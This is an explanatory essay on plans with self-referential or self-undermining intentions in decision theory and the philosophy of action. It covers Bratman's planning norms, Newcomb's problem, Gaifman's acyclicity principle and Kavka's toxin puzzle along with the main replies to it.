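# Plans with self-referential or self-undermining intentions in decision theory

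## What are intentions and plans, and how does decision theory represent them?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It usually considers single acts, such as buying a lottery ticket or placing a bet. The philosophy of action studies what it is to act and to intend. Plans are relevant to both fields because a person who makes a plan compares courses of action and forms intentions to carry one out.

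Most plans pose no problem for either field, but some contain intentions that refer to themselves or to the agent's own later decisions, and some have parts that undermine one another. The best-known case is the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. In it, a billionaire offers a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin and nothing for drinking it. Assessing such a plan requires both fields, because it takes an account of what intentions are for and a method of scoring plans.

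### Intentions and the norms on plans

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something in the future, acting with a further intention (typing in order to write an opening sentence), and doing something intentionally. Plans consist of intentions for the future. To have such an intention is to be settled on doing something, and the intention normally lasts until the time for action and then guides what the agent does. Being settled differs from wanting. A diner may want the chocolate cake most and still not have decided to order it, which is why *Intention* describes intention as "not merely predominant desire".

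Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gave two reasons for settling things ahead of time. Deliberation takes time, and people often have little of it at the moment of action, so it helps to do some of the thinking beforehand. People also need to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, so his wife can plan to meet him and he can arrange the rest of the weekend around the flight. The plan is partial at first, with no decision yet on how to reach the airport, and he fills it in as Sunday approaches.

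Bratman holds that plans can serve this function only if they meet certain norms. Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* illustrates these norms with Anna, who wakes with a toothache and decides to see a dentist.

- **Consistency.** An agent's plans must fit with one another and with what she believes. Anna may not book the dentist and a trip to the driving-licence office for the same hour.
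- **Means-end coherence.** An agent who plans an end must settle on the means in time. Anna needs some way of getting to the surgery, so she orders a taxi.
- **Stability.** An agent should not keep reopening questions that she has settled. With the taxi on its way, Anna keeps the appointment.

Bratman's Sunday journey shows how the first two norms work together. Means-end coherence requires him to decide how to reach the airport. Consistency rules out the afternoon limousine, because he has already arranged to see an old friend then. He chooses between the remaining options, a taxi and a bus, in the ordinary way, by weighing speed against cost.

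Stability is the most contested of the norms. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which suggests that an agent has no reason to stand by it once her view of the situation changes. Bratman answers with the example of a man who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and learns on the way that a string quartet is also playing. If he reconsidered, he might well prefer the quartet. But reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements he has built around the theatre. If these drawbacks outweigh what he would gain by switching, it is reasonable for him to go to the theatre, even though reconsidering would have led him elsewhere. If he came to believe that he could not get in at all, he would have to reconsider, since nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they cannot do. This defence of stability rests mostly on the limits of human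 thinkers. It gives much less support to sticking with a plan when reconsidering has no drawbacks and the agent has learned nothing new, as in the toxin puzzle.

In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman asks why these norms should be norms of rationality at all. People don't object to inconsistent wishes. For example, a person can wish to be a millionaire and also wish not to spend much time earning money. According to Stanford News, Bratman answers that coherence among plans is both useful and essential to governing one's own life.

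Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, added that someone who rationally plans a series of actions must suppose, at least implicitly, that carrying out each step will be rationally permissible when its time comes. Anna meets this requirement because her tooth will still need treatment when she sits down in the chair. A planner fails to meet it if she can already see that a step will be pointless when she reaches it.

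### Trees, plans and expected utility

Decision theorists use a tree to represent a problem that unfolds over time. The agent chooses which branch to follow at each choice point, while a random process with known probabilities determines the branch at each chance point. Every path through the tree ends in a payoff, a number for how good that ending is for the agent.

Van Hees and Roy (2007) give a small example in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*. At the first choice point, the agent can take a sure payoff of 40 or accept the toss of a fair coin. Heads gives her 100. Tails takes her to a second choice point, where she picks between 0 and 100. A plan is a set of instructions for each choice point the agent can reach by following it, so this example contains three plans. "Take the 40" is a complete plan even though it doesn't cover the second choice, because an agent who follows it never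 reaches that point.

The expected value of a plan is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payoff | 1 × 40 | 40 |
| Toss the coin; after tails, pick 0 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 | 50 |
| Toss the coin; after tails, pick 100 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 | 100 |

When the payoffs measure how much the agent values each outcome, and not merely sums of money, the result is the plan's expected utility. The standard rule is to choose an option whose expected utility no other option exceeds. For a single act A, with S standing for the possible states of the world, the formula is

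EU(A) = the sum, over every S, of P(S if A) × U(A and S).

The words "if A" matter because an act can change how likely an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who puts his books away because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely.

An agent can evaluate a tree more quickly by working backward than by scoring every plan. She starts at the last choice point, works out what she would choose there, and gives that point the value of what that choice would bring. Then she moves back one step and repeats the process. In the coin example, she would choose 100 over 0 after tails, so the toss leads to 100 either way and is better than the sure 40.

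An agent who reasons backward predicts what they will choose later, and this prediction can change what they should choose now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the story of Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the Sirens. He would most like to sail past unbound and continue home. His second choice is to reach home after the humiliation of being bound to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island for good. He knows that the Sirens' song will change his preferences and that, once he hears it, he will choose to stay. Sailing unbound would therefore lead to the outcome he now ranks last, so he has the crew tie him up. If he simply picked the most attractive path, without predicting his later choice, he would sail unbound.

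### Payoffs over the whole problem and payoffs still to come

An agent at a later choice point may already have gained or lost something, so her payoff can be counted in two ways. The global payoff is the total over the whole decision problem, including what she has already received. The subsequent payoff is what she can still gain from the present choice point onwards. At the first choice point she has received nothing yet, so the two are equal for every plan.

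Later, the global and subsequent payoffs differ, but often this doesn't change which option ranks higher. Suppose an agent has already collected 40 and now chooses between 10 more and 25 more. The global payoffs are 50 and 65, and the subsequent payoffs are 10 and 25. The second option is better on both measures, because she keeps the 40 whichever she picks.

The measures can give different rankings when an earlier payment depended on what the agent was going to do later. Suppose that a farmer offers a neighbour 100 on Monday for help on Friday. Helping takes effort equivalent to a loss of 30, and she faces no penalty if she stays at home. The farmer is a perfect judge of people and pays only those who will turn up. On Monday the neighbour can complete two plans. She can take the money and help, for a global payoff of 70, or do neither, for a global payoff of 0. If she takes the money, then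 by Friday she already has the 100, so helping has a subsequent payoff of −30 and staying at home has one of 0. The better plan by global payoff therefore contains a step that is the worse act by subsequent payoff. Taking the money and then staying at home would bring her 100, but she cannot complete that plan because the farmer would have foreseen it and not paid her. The toxin puzzle has much the same structure, except that the payment is for an intention rather than a correctly foreseen act.

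### Newcomb's problem

The neighbour's act on Friday is excellent evidence that the farmer paid on Monday, but it cannot have caused the payment. Should the neighbour still count the act as making a difference to the payment? Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, raises the same question with a single choice. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both.

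| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In evidential decision theory, P(S if A) is the probability of the state conditional on the act, so an act counts as evidence about the world. If the forecast is right nine times in ten whichever choice the agent makes, taking one box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so she should take one box. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, holding fixed what they cannot influence. The forecast lies in the past, so the probability p that it was "one box" is the same for both acts. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent should take both.

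Defenders of the causal rule often turn to cases where the right choice is less disputed. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, uses one in which smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. Smoking is evidence of having the gene, but giving it up would not prevent cancer, so abstaining for that reason looks like a mistake. The main argument against the causal rule is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can add that it would be rational, before the forecast, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although the act itself remains irrational.

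### The missing place for intending

The coin tree shows acts, chance events and payoffs, but not whether the agent intended, before the toss, to pick 100 after tails. The expected utility rule assesses acts by their possible outcomes. Van Hees and Roy observe that there is "almost no mention" of intentions in standard decision theory, but they think this omission does little harm for many purposes. An ideal agent, who can work out any tree without effort, can select a full plan at the start, and her intentions are then just that plan. They suggest that intentions at most help her settle on one of several equally good plans.

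Pollock objects that even extending decision theory from acts to plans needs a defence. Classical decision theory is about choosing acts one at a time, but a good plan may prescribe acts that an agent would not choose individually, as in the example of the neighbour's Friday. A theorist who scores whole plans therefore cannot justify doing so just by appealing to a theory about single acts.

Another way to represent intentions is to describe the outcomes more fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if an agent cares about honouring her commitments, the outcomes should include whether she does so, and "stayed at home" becomes "stayed at home and broke my word". Her preferences on Friday will then already reflect the value she places on keeping her word. This works for agents who have such concerns, but not for an agent who has none and is offered money for having a certain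 intention at midnight. Her intention would earn the money whether or not she later acted on it, and a tree whose only branches are outward acts and chance events has no branch for forming it.

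## In what ways can an intention refer to itself or defeat itself?

Some philosophers think that every intention refers to itself, including ordinary ones like the intention to order a taxi as well as odd ones that earn money just by existing. Gilbert Harman, in "Practical Reasoning" (1976), and John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), held that anyone who intends to do A has an intention with the content "because of this very intention, I will do A". On their view, if self-reference were a fault in itself, all planning would be faulty.

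### Self-reference in ordinary intentions

Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, explains Searle's version through the conditions for fulfilling an intention. A woman's intention to raise her arm is fulfilled only if that intention helps cause her arm to go up. Searle also distinguishes the prior intention, which she forms before acting, from the intention in action, which guides the movement. The prior intention represents the whole sequence, in which the intention in action causes the arm to rise.

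Searle needs this extra link because an intention can cause the right movement in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, but he doesn't shake intentionally. On Searle's account, this is because no intention in action guides the movement.

Alfred Mele replied that the main arguments for the thesis fail and that the thesis has problems of its own. Another case from the encyclopedia gives one reason to doubt it. A person intends to skip breakfast, then skips it only because he forgets about it. He seems to have done what he intended, though not intentionally. If he had intended to skip breakfast because of that very intention, forgetting would have left the intention unfulfilled. Harman and Searle could insist that it was unfulfilled, but most people would find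 that plausible only if they already accepted the thesis.

Pacherie reports that other critics think Searle attributes too sophisticated a content to someone who is simply acting. A toddler can reach for a biscuit without thinking about intentions or causes. Searle answers that his critics confuse what an intention represents with how a theorist describes it. The toddler doesn't need the concept of causation for the causal condition to apply to her. Pacherie accepts this distinction but thinks Searle still has to explain how the condition could be part of what the agent herself has in mind.

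The self-reference is harmless even if Harman and Searle are right. The sentence "This sentence contains five words" also refers to itself, and anyone can verify it by counting. In the same way, whether the woman fulfils her intention depends on whether her arm goes up and why. Having the intention doesn't remove her reason for raising her arm or her ability to do so.

Some intentions refer to the agent's own later decisions. Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, recalls Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has resolved never to gamble again. When he next has the chance, he finds that his resolution is only a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing. Ferrero adds the philosopher Richard Moran's worry that anyone who can bind himself must recognise that he can also unbind himself. A resolution such as "I will stop, and I will not reconsider" may therefore be weak, but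 it isn't contradictory, and the gambler can keep it if he chooses to.

### Aiming at two targets

An intention that is unproblematic alone may still clash with another. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) used a video game to examine such a clash. He argued against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do it.

The example has three versions. In the first, a skilled player steers a missile towards a single target, doubts that he will succeed, and hits it through his skill. Bratman says that he hits it intentionally. In the second, the ambidextrous player plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally. In the third, Bratman links the machines so that both shut down if the player is about to hit both targets at once. The player knows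 that he cannot hit both, but hitting either one earns a reward. Since each is hard to hit, he decides to try for both.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is sensible. Suppose he has an independent 0.3 chance of success in each game. Playing one game gives him a 0.3 chance of the reward. If he plays both, he wins when exactly one missile is on course, which has a chance of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. More generally, if p is the chance of success in each game, playing both gives him a 2p(1 − p) chance of the reward, which is greater than p whenever p is between 0 and one half.

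Suppose the player hits target 1. He has done so intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. He tried just as hard to hit target 2, so he must have intended to hit that as well. But he knew he couldn't hit both, so having both intentions would break the consistency norm. The Simple View therefore implies that he is irrational, although his strategy is reasonable. Bratman concludes that the view is false. The player tries to hit each target without intending to hit each, and perhaps he intends only to try both games.

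A defender of the Simple View could say that the player intentionally hits only "one of the two targets", and that he intended exactly this. Bratman thinks this description would fit someone who fires a single gun at two targets close together. But the video-game player guides each missile by watching its own target, and he stops trying to hit target 1 because he sees that he has hit that one.

Bratman's argument relies on the consistency norm, which only requires people not to intend what their beliefs rule out. Some philosophers hold the stronger view that people intend only what they believe they will do. This would give a quicker argument, since the player doesn't believe that he will hit either target, but Bratman doubts that view. He might intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that he is absent-minded and may cycle straight past.

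Not everyone accepts that a person can try to do something without intending to do it. For philosophers who think that the player rationally intends to hit both targets, Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, offers a weaker norm. The usual norm forbids intending two ends if the agent believes that achieving one would prevent the other. Núñez's norm forbids it only if the agent believes that *intending* one would prevent the other. The player satisfies this norm, since intending to hit a difficult target doesn't guarantee a hit. If target 1 were so easy that intending to hit it guaranteed a hit, he would sabotage his own pursuit of target 2 by intending to hit both. In the calculation above, a player who never misses has p = 1, and his chance of a reward from playing both games is zero.

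Bratman and these philosophers disagree partly about what "intend" means, and both sides think the player's strategy is reasonable. Núñez's norm is also useful because it separates the effects of achieving an end from the effects of intending it, and some plans fail only because of the effects of intending the end.

### How plans defeat themselves

Some plans are impossible to carry out, such as hitting both of the linked targets or being at the dentist's and the driving-licence office at the same time. No path through a correctly drawn decision tree corresponds to such a plan, so an agent who uses the tree will never select it.

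In other plans, the agent can perform every step but a later step cancels an earlier one. Suppose a gardener plans to plant bulbs in October and lay a patio over the same bed in November. He can do both, so the decision tree contains this path, but its value is low because he pays for bulbs that will never flower. He will notice the fault if he scores the plan as a whole, but he may miss it if he considers the planting and the paving separately, since each could look worthwhile on its own.

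Adopting a plan may also remove the agent's reason to carry it out. Suppose a man who cannot sleep decides at midnight to see a doctor in the morning. The decision calms him, he sleeps well, and when he wakes he has no reason to go. He is still able to go, and no step of his plan cancels another. The toxin puzzle has the same form, except that the intention earns the agent a million dollars instead of a good night's sleep.

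This fault is harder to detect than the gardener's, because an ordinary decision tree has no branch for the man's decision at midnight. He doesn't violate Núñez's norm either, because his intention to see the doctor gives him the sleep he wanted rather than preventing it. He no longer needs the doctor because he can sleep.

Adopting a plan can also make it impossible to carry out. For example, nobody can follow a plan to do something on the spur of the moment at noon tomorrow, because an act planned in advance isn't spontaneous.

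Two artificial rules show what happens when an act and the intention to perform it depend on each other. Let i be 1 if an agent intends to do X and 0 otherwise, and let x be 1 if it does X and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent does X exactly when it intends to, so x = i.

The rule "do X if and only if I do not intend X" requires x = 1 − i. Since x = i, this becomes i = 1 − i, so i = 1/2. But i must be 0 or 1, because the agent either intends X or does not, so the rule has no solution. The rule "do X if and only if I intend X" requires x = i, which is already true of this agent, so i = 0 and i = 1 are both solutions.

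| Rule | Agent intends X and does it | Agent does not intend X and does not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Do X if and only if I do not intend X | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Do X if and only if I intend X | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |

Both solutions to "do X if and only if I intend X" are fixed points, meaning choices that remain supported once the agent takes them into account. The rule doesn't favor either one, so the agent needs another reason to choose between them, such as that X would be pleasant.

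These rules are illustrations, and they assume an agent whose acts always match its intentions. The rule "do X if and only if I do not intend X" leads to a contradiction only because of this assumption. A human being could keep the rule by doing X absent-mindedly.

### Offers that depend on whether the choice is rational

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, finds both patterns in offers that depend on the chooser's rationality, and compares them with two sentences from logic. The Liar, "this sentence is false", leads to a contradiction whether we suppose it is true or false. The Truth Teller, "this sentence is true", causes no contradiction either way, but nothing settles which it is.

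In Gaifman's version of the Liar, Adam may take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. Mr Z, whom Adam trusts completely, promises him a further $100 if he acts irrationally. Gaifman counts a choice as rational, roughly, if the agent believes no alternative would be better for him. Adam first considers taking one box to earn the bonus. But if he expects to receive $110 by doing so, taking one box is rational, and he gets only $10. He then considers taking both boxes as the irrational option, but he would lose the bonus for the same reason. Whatever he chooses, he will immediately think the other choice would have been better.

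Adam might conclude that he cannot win the bonus, and so take both boxes for $20. Gaifman points out that the problem then returns. If taking both boxes is the only rational choice, taking just one is irrational, and it seems Adam could earn the bonus by taking just one after all.

Gaifman's remedy is to exclude Mr Z's promise from Adam's deliberation. He defends a general principle of acyclicity, under which an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the available options but not, in any essential way, to his own choosing among them. Adam may reason that two boxes contain more than one, but not that choosing two boxes for that reason would be rational and lose him the bonus. His remaining reason is that $20 is more than $10, so he takes both boxes. Other people can still judge whether he has met Mr Z's condition. If he took one box on a whim, believing it to be the worse option,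 he would receive the $100 and probably be surprised.

If Mr Z instead promises the $100 for acting rationally, Adam takes both boxes, expects $120 and receives it. But the bonus gives him no extra reason to take the second box. If opening that box cost him $11, the rational choice would be to leave it shut, and opening it would lose him a dollar and the bonus.

Gaifman's other main example involves an ordinary loan. Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Eve assigns a value of 13 to full repayment, 7 to repayment without the interest, −16 to losing the money and 0 to not lending. She puts the chances of the three lending outcomes at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so lending has an expected utility of 8.9. Then she meets Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting what people will do. Cassandra puts the chances at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and advises against the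 loan, but also predicts that Eve will make it anyway.

Eve combines Cassandra's probabilities with her own, giving Cassandra's a weight of 0.8 and hers a weight of 0.2. Lending now has an expected utility of −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's prediction about her false. If Eve therefore lowers Cassandra's weight to 0.7, the expected utility of lending rises to 0.36, and she should lend. Lending would make the prediction true and raise Cassandra's weight above 0.8, so she should refuse. Each choice gives Eve evidence that she should make the other, a difficulty that also arises in other decision problems. Gaifman argues that she cannot use Cassandra's expertise to guide her choice while using the same choice to measure that expertise, so she should set the prediction about herself aside, keep the weight at 0.8 and refuse the loan.

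This answer is convincing in Eve's case. Her choice affects what she knows about Cassandra's reliability, but it doesn't make Cassandra better or worse at judging Clive. The answer is less satisfying for Adam, who leaves with $20, whereas a man who took one box on a whim would leave with $110. Gaifman can reply that no course of reasoning would have won Adam the larger sum. Causal decision theorists make a similar reply about Newcomb's problem.

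Newcomb's problem also shows a limit of the principle. Gaifman infers from the principle that an agent must treat her choice as statistically independent of any event on which she thinks it has no bearing. So if she thinks her choice has no bearing on what is in the opaque box, she should take both boxes. But Gaifman asks whether she can keep believing this after seeing, in trial after trial, that people who take one box find a fortune in it. She cannot use the principle to settle this question, because she has to decide what her choice bears on before she can apply it.

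The philosopher Gerogiorgakis argues that an agent can follow Gaifman's principle and still end up in a cycle. His example is the ancient crocodile paradox, in which a crocodile seizes a child and promises to return it if the parent correctly predicts what the crocodile will do. The parent predicts that it will keep the child. If it does, the prediction is correct and it must return the child, but returning the child would make the prediction wrong. As IFLScience reports, Gerogiorgakis recasts this as a game with four possible pairs of strategies, not all of them cyclic. One pair is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. He argues that choosing this equilibrium follows Gaifman's principle but is still cyclic. If he is right, the principle doesn't exclude every case it was meant to.

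Gaifman allows one exception to the principle, for choices that send a signal to someone else. He might meet a friend at the airport, although she doesn't need his help, so that she will know he chose to come. This exception is sensible, but its limits are unclear. Some people choose an act because they like to think of themselves as the kind of person who would choose it. Gaifman suggests that such a person is addressing her own future self, or is somehow divided. If a future self can be the audience for a signal, many reasons that refer to one's own choosing become acceptable again.

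The principle applies to rewards for intending. Gaifman imagines that Mr Z offers $100 for choosing to do something, rather than for doing it, and has a device that detects whether the choice is genuine. Gaifman thinks it would be incoherent to try to produce the required state for the money: "I cannot try to have an intention in order to have this intention." But his principle allows an agent's reasons to refer to her past and future choices. She could therefore visit a hypnotist today because the visit would cause her to form the intention tomorrow, since these are separate choices.

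## Why can a reward for intending fail to produce the intention?

Mr Z offered money for a choice, whatever it was, but in the toxin puzzle the money is for intending to do something unpleasant. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagined a billionaire who places a vial of toxin in front of someone. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but cause no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will detect whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will reach her account hours before the time for drinking, and she is free to change her mind once she has been paid.

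Kavka puts no price on the illness. If a day's sickness is as bad for her as losing $10,000, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Intends at midnight | Does not intend at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks in the afternoon | 990,000 | −10,000 |
| Does not drink | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The best result is to intend to drink the toxin and then not do it, so at first she aims for that. But someone who plans at midnight to change her mind in the morning doesn't intend to drink; at most, she intends to intend. She would settle for 990,000, so she considers actually drinking. Yet she can already see at midnight that by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and that drinking will leave her 10,000 worse off in both cases.

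Kavka rules out the obvious ways around the problem. The agent's son suggests that she bind herself by, for example, signing away all her assets to her least favourite political party unless she drinks, or hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Either arrangement would give her a good reason to drink, but the billionaire's contract forbids outside incentives, as well as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or arranging to forget the relevant facts. A promise to herself might help if she took pride in never releasing herself from such promises, but she doesn't. She looks for evidence that earlier winners drank the toxin, just as one-boxers are the ones who find the million in Newcomb's problem, but learns that nobody has received the offer before. As midnight approaches, she is gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the toxin.

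Kavka takes intentions to be dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. If an intention were a command to oneself, someone offered a reward for having an intention at midnight could win it by giving herself the command then, and winning doesn't seem that easy. He thinks intentions are only partly voluntary, much as beliefs are, because reasons for acting limit what people can intend as evidence limits what they can believe.

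Kavka's second conclusion is that people judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act is rational. These standards usually agree, but they conflict in the toxin puzzle, where the agent can win a million dollars by intending to drink the toxin but has no reason to drink it. She therefore has to give up acting rationally, intending rationally, or some other part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she can win without drinking.

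The toxin puzzle extends an argument about nuclear deterrence. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its enemy would probably detect a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons against it. The intention is conditional on an attack, and if it works, no attack comes. Kavka called an intention's effects autonomous when, like deterrence, they don't come about through performing the intended act. He derived three paradoxes. First, it can be right to form an intention to do something wrong. Second, a rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention, although a vengeful one can. Third, a good agent may therefore be right to try to corrupt himself. Kavka traced the conflict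 to the fact that an intention ends one act, forming it, and begins another, carrying it out. The toxin puzzle shows that a similar conflict can arise without a condition or moral stakes.

### Impossible or only irrational?

The claim that she "cannot" intend to drink the toxin could mean that the intention is impossible or only that it is irrational. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) distinguishes two kinds of constraint. A metaphysical constraint is a condition that a state must meet to be an intention at all. A rational constraint is a condition that an agent must meet to form the intention rationally, though she might still acquire it in some other way, such as through hypnosis, without meeting it. The billionaire's scanner detects intentions whether or not they are rational, so Bratman's linking principle, that it is rational to form an intention only if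 one expects that carrying it out will be rational, cannot by itself show that nobody would win.

Morauta's *In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend* (2010) also separates what human psychology allows from what the concept of intention allows. Anything people can actually do is conceptually possible, so one person who formed an intention for the sake of a reward would refute the claim that doing so is conceptually impossible. But it could be conceptually possible and still be beyond every human being.

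### Must the reasons be reasons for the act?

Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah hold that a person can form an intention only by responding to reasons for the intended act. On this view, the million dollars is a reason of the wrong kind, because it counts in favour of intending to drink the toxin but not of drinking it.

Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, argues that people can no more intend at will than believe at will. In her main example, a man's life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, but he doesn't believe it and is a terrible liar. He has an overwhelming reason to want the belief, but being convinced by that reason only leads him to believe that it would be good to believe the butler is innocent. To believe that the butler is innocent, he would have to be convinced by reasons that bear on whether the butler did it. She calls these reasons constitutive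 and the others extrinsic. In the toxin puzzle, the prize likewise bears on whether it would be good to intend to drink, but to form that intention the agent has to settle whether to drink.

People often seem to form intentions for the sake of autonomous effects, which is a difficulty for this explanation. In one of Morauta's examples, Claire cannot decide whether to see a film tonight or stay at home and have dinner with friends. The pros and cons are evenly balanced, and her dithering is keeping her from her work. She decides on the film, partly because deciding will put the matter out of her mind. That benefit is no reason to go to the film, since she would get her afternoon's work done even if the cinema closed before she arrived. Randolph Clarke gives a similar case. In Thomas Pink's example, as Rudy-Hiller reports it, someone picks one option because she knows her intention to take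 it will stay firmer than an intention to take any other, and she wants her later actions to match her present plans.

Hieronymi and Shah could reply that Claire's need to work explains only why she makes up her mind now. Deciding to stay at home would have cleared her mind just as well, so the attractions of the film might still be her only reasons for intending to see it. Morauta gives another case that avoids this reply. A billionaire offers him a million dollars if, thirty seconds from now, he intends to raise his arm thirty seconds after that. As in the toxin puzzle, he would be paid before the time came to act. The prize is for one particular intention, so it isn't just an incentive to make up his mind. Morauta is fairly sure that he could win, perhaps with a little practice, and quite sure that somebody could.

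Nobody has tried the case, so this is a judgement, but it is hard to believe that no one could win the prize. If even one person could win it by forming the intention for the sake of the money, then an intention doesn't have to rest on reasons for the act.

Heuer (2018), in *Reasons to Intend*, argues on different grounds that classifying the prize as the wrong kind of reason doesn't explain why someone can't form the intention. Unlike Morauta, she thinks that people cannot respond directly to rewards for intending. But even if such rewards were not reasons, someone could mistakenly think they were and would be just as unable to form the intention in response.

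### Must the agent expect a good reason to act?

Kavka's explanation can allow autonomous effects to influence an intention, provided that the agent also expects to have a reason for the act. Claire meets this condition because the film has attractions of its own, but the person with the vial does not. Rudy-Hiller states the principle in terms of normative reasons, which are considerations that justify an act. In this version, an agent cannot intend now to do something later if she believes that she will then have no normative reason to do it.

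In that form, the principle also rules out winning the prize for intending to raise an arm, since the agent has no reason to raise it. But Kavka wrote only that an agent with no reason to act cannot intend to, "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act". Raising an arm does no harm, so the arm case is not an objection to his claim.

In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Alfred Mele (1992) tries to construct an agent who could win the original prize. He begins with Fred, who slips the toxin into his afternoon tea and arranges to forget doing so. At midnight, Fred intends to drink the toxin tomorrow without realising it. He has a reason to drink tea but no reason to drink toxin. Fred earns nothing, because the contract forbids forgetting, but he does intend to drink. Some of the puzzle's difficulty therefore comes from the billionaire's rules and not from the nature of intention.

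Ted, Mele's main character, breaks none of the rules. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-fatal liquid toxin near him, by one trick or another, unless Ted is going to drink it intentionally anyway. Ted doesn't care whether he drinks toxins intentionally or unintentionally. He also never loses an intention except by deliberately abandoning it, which he does only if he has a reason. When the billionaire makes the offer, Ted's choices are as follows:

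- **If he doesn't intend to drink,** he will drink unintentionally, for a payoff of −10,000.
- **If he intends to drink,** he will drink intentionally, for a payoff of 990,000.

Ted therefore settles on stirring the toxin into a milkshake and drinking it just after noon. Once the money has arrived, he still has no reason to drink, but he has no reason to abandon his intention either, because abandoning it wouldn't spare him the illness. So the intention lasts, and he carries it out. Mele concludes that it was possible and rational for Ted to form the intention.

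Mele argues that Ted can intend to drink even though he regards his drinking as inevitable, because he can control whether he drinks intentionally, though not whether he drinks. Rudy-Hiller supports this with a more realistic example. Laura, who has Tourette syndrome, knows during a philosophy talk that she will start swearing involuntarily within a minute. She decides to swear at once, perhaps to gain a sense of control. The example is good evidence that people can intend what they expect to happen anyway, but it doesn't show that they can do so without a reason for the act, because Laura has one.

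Whether Ted refutes the cautious version of Kavka's claim depends on whether he has a reason not to drink the toxin. Mele compares him with Sam, who knows he cannot swim but could win a million dollars by swimming the English Channel. If people have reasons only for what they believe they might manage, Sam has no reason to swim the Channel and Ted has no reason to avoid the toxin, so Ted's case falls outside the claim. If people can have reasons for things they cannot do, the coming illness gives Ted a reason not to drink, and he is a counterexample. Mele thinks that Ted's success is compatible with either view of reasons.

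Kavka pointed out to Mele that Ted's case is less far-fetched when applied to nuclear deterrence. A president might believe that after a large attack, the surviving generals would retaliate whatever he did, even if he ordered them to hold back. He could then form the intention to retaliate because having it would help deter an attack, just as Ted forms his for the money.

*Toxic intentions* (2024) reports three experiments based on the puzzle. The results suggest that the ordinary concept of intention doesn't require a practical reason for the intended act, and that people regard intentions as no less voluntary than decisions. This counts against treating Kavka's constraint as part of what the word "intention" means. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone could win the prize, since people may be wrong about what they could bring themselves to intend.

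### Must the agent not believe that she won't try?

Mele explains the difference between Ted and everyone else by their beliefs about what they will do. Setting aside unconscious intentions, he holds that nobody can intend to do something while convinced that she won't even try. An ordinary person sees that she will have no reason to drink the toxin and a strong reason not to, so she concludes that she won't try, whereas Ted fully expects to drink it.

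This explanation fits the other cases too. Claire can expect to go to the film once she has chosen it, and Morauta can expect to raise his arm. The principle is also weak enough to allow for ordinary doubt, such as Bratman's doubt about whether he will remember to stop at the bookshop.

Some ordinary people might still be able to win the prize. Morauta points out that not everyone who received the offer would believe they weren't going to drink. Some people are unreflective, and some think they always do what they have decided to do. Mele makes the prize harder to win by requiring the agent to be convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink. This excludes a person with a heroic commitment to honouring her intentions, since that commitment would give her a reason to drink.

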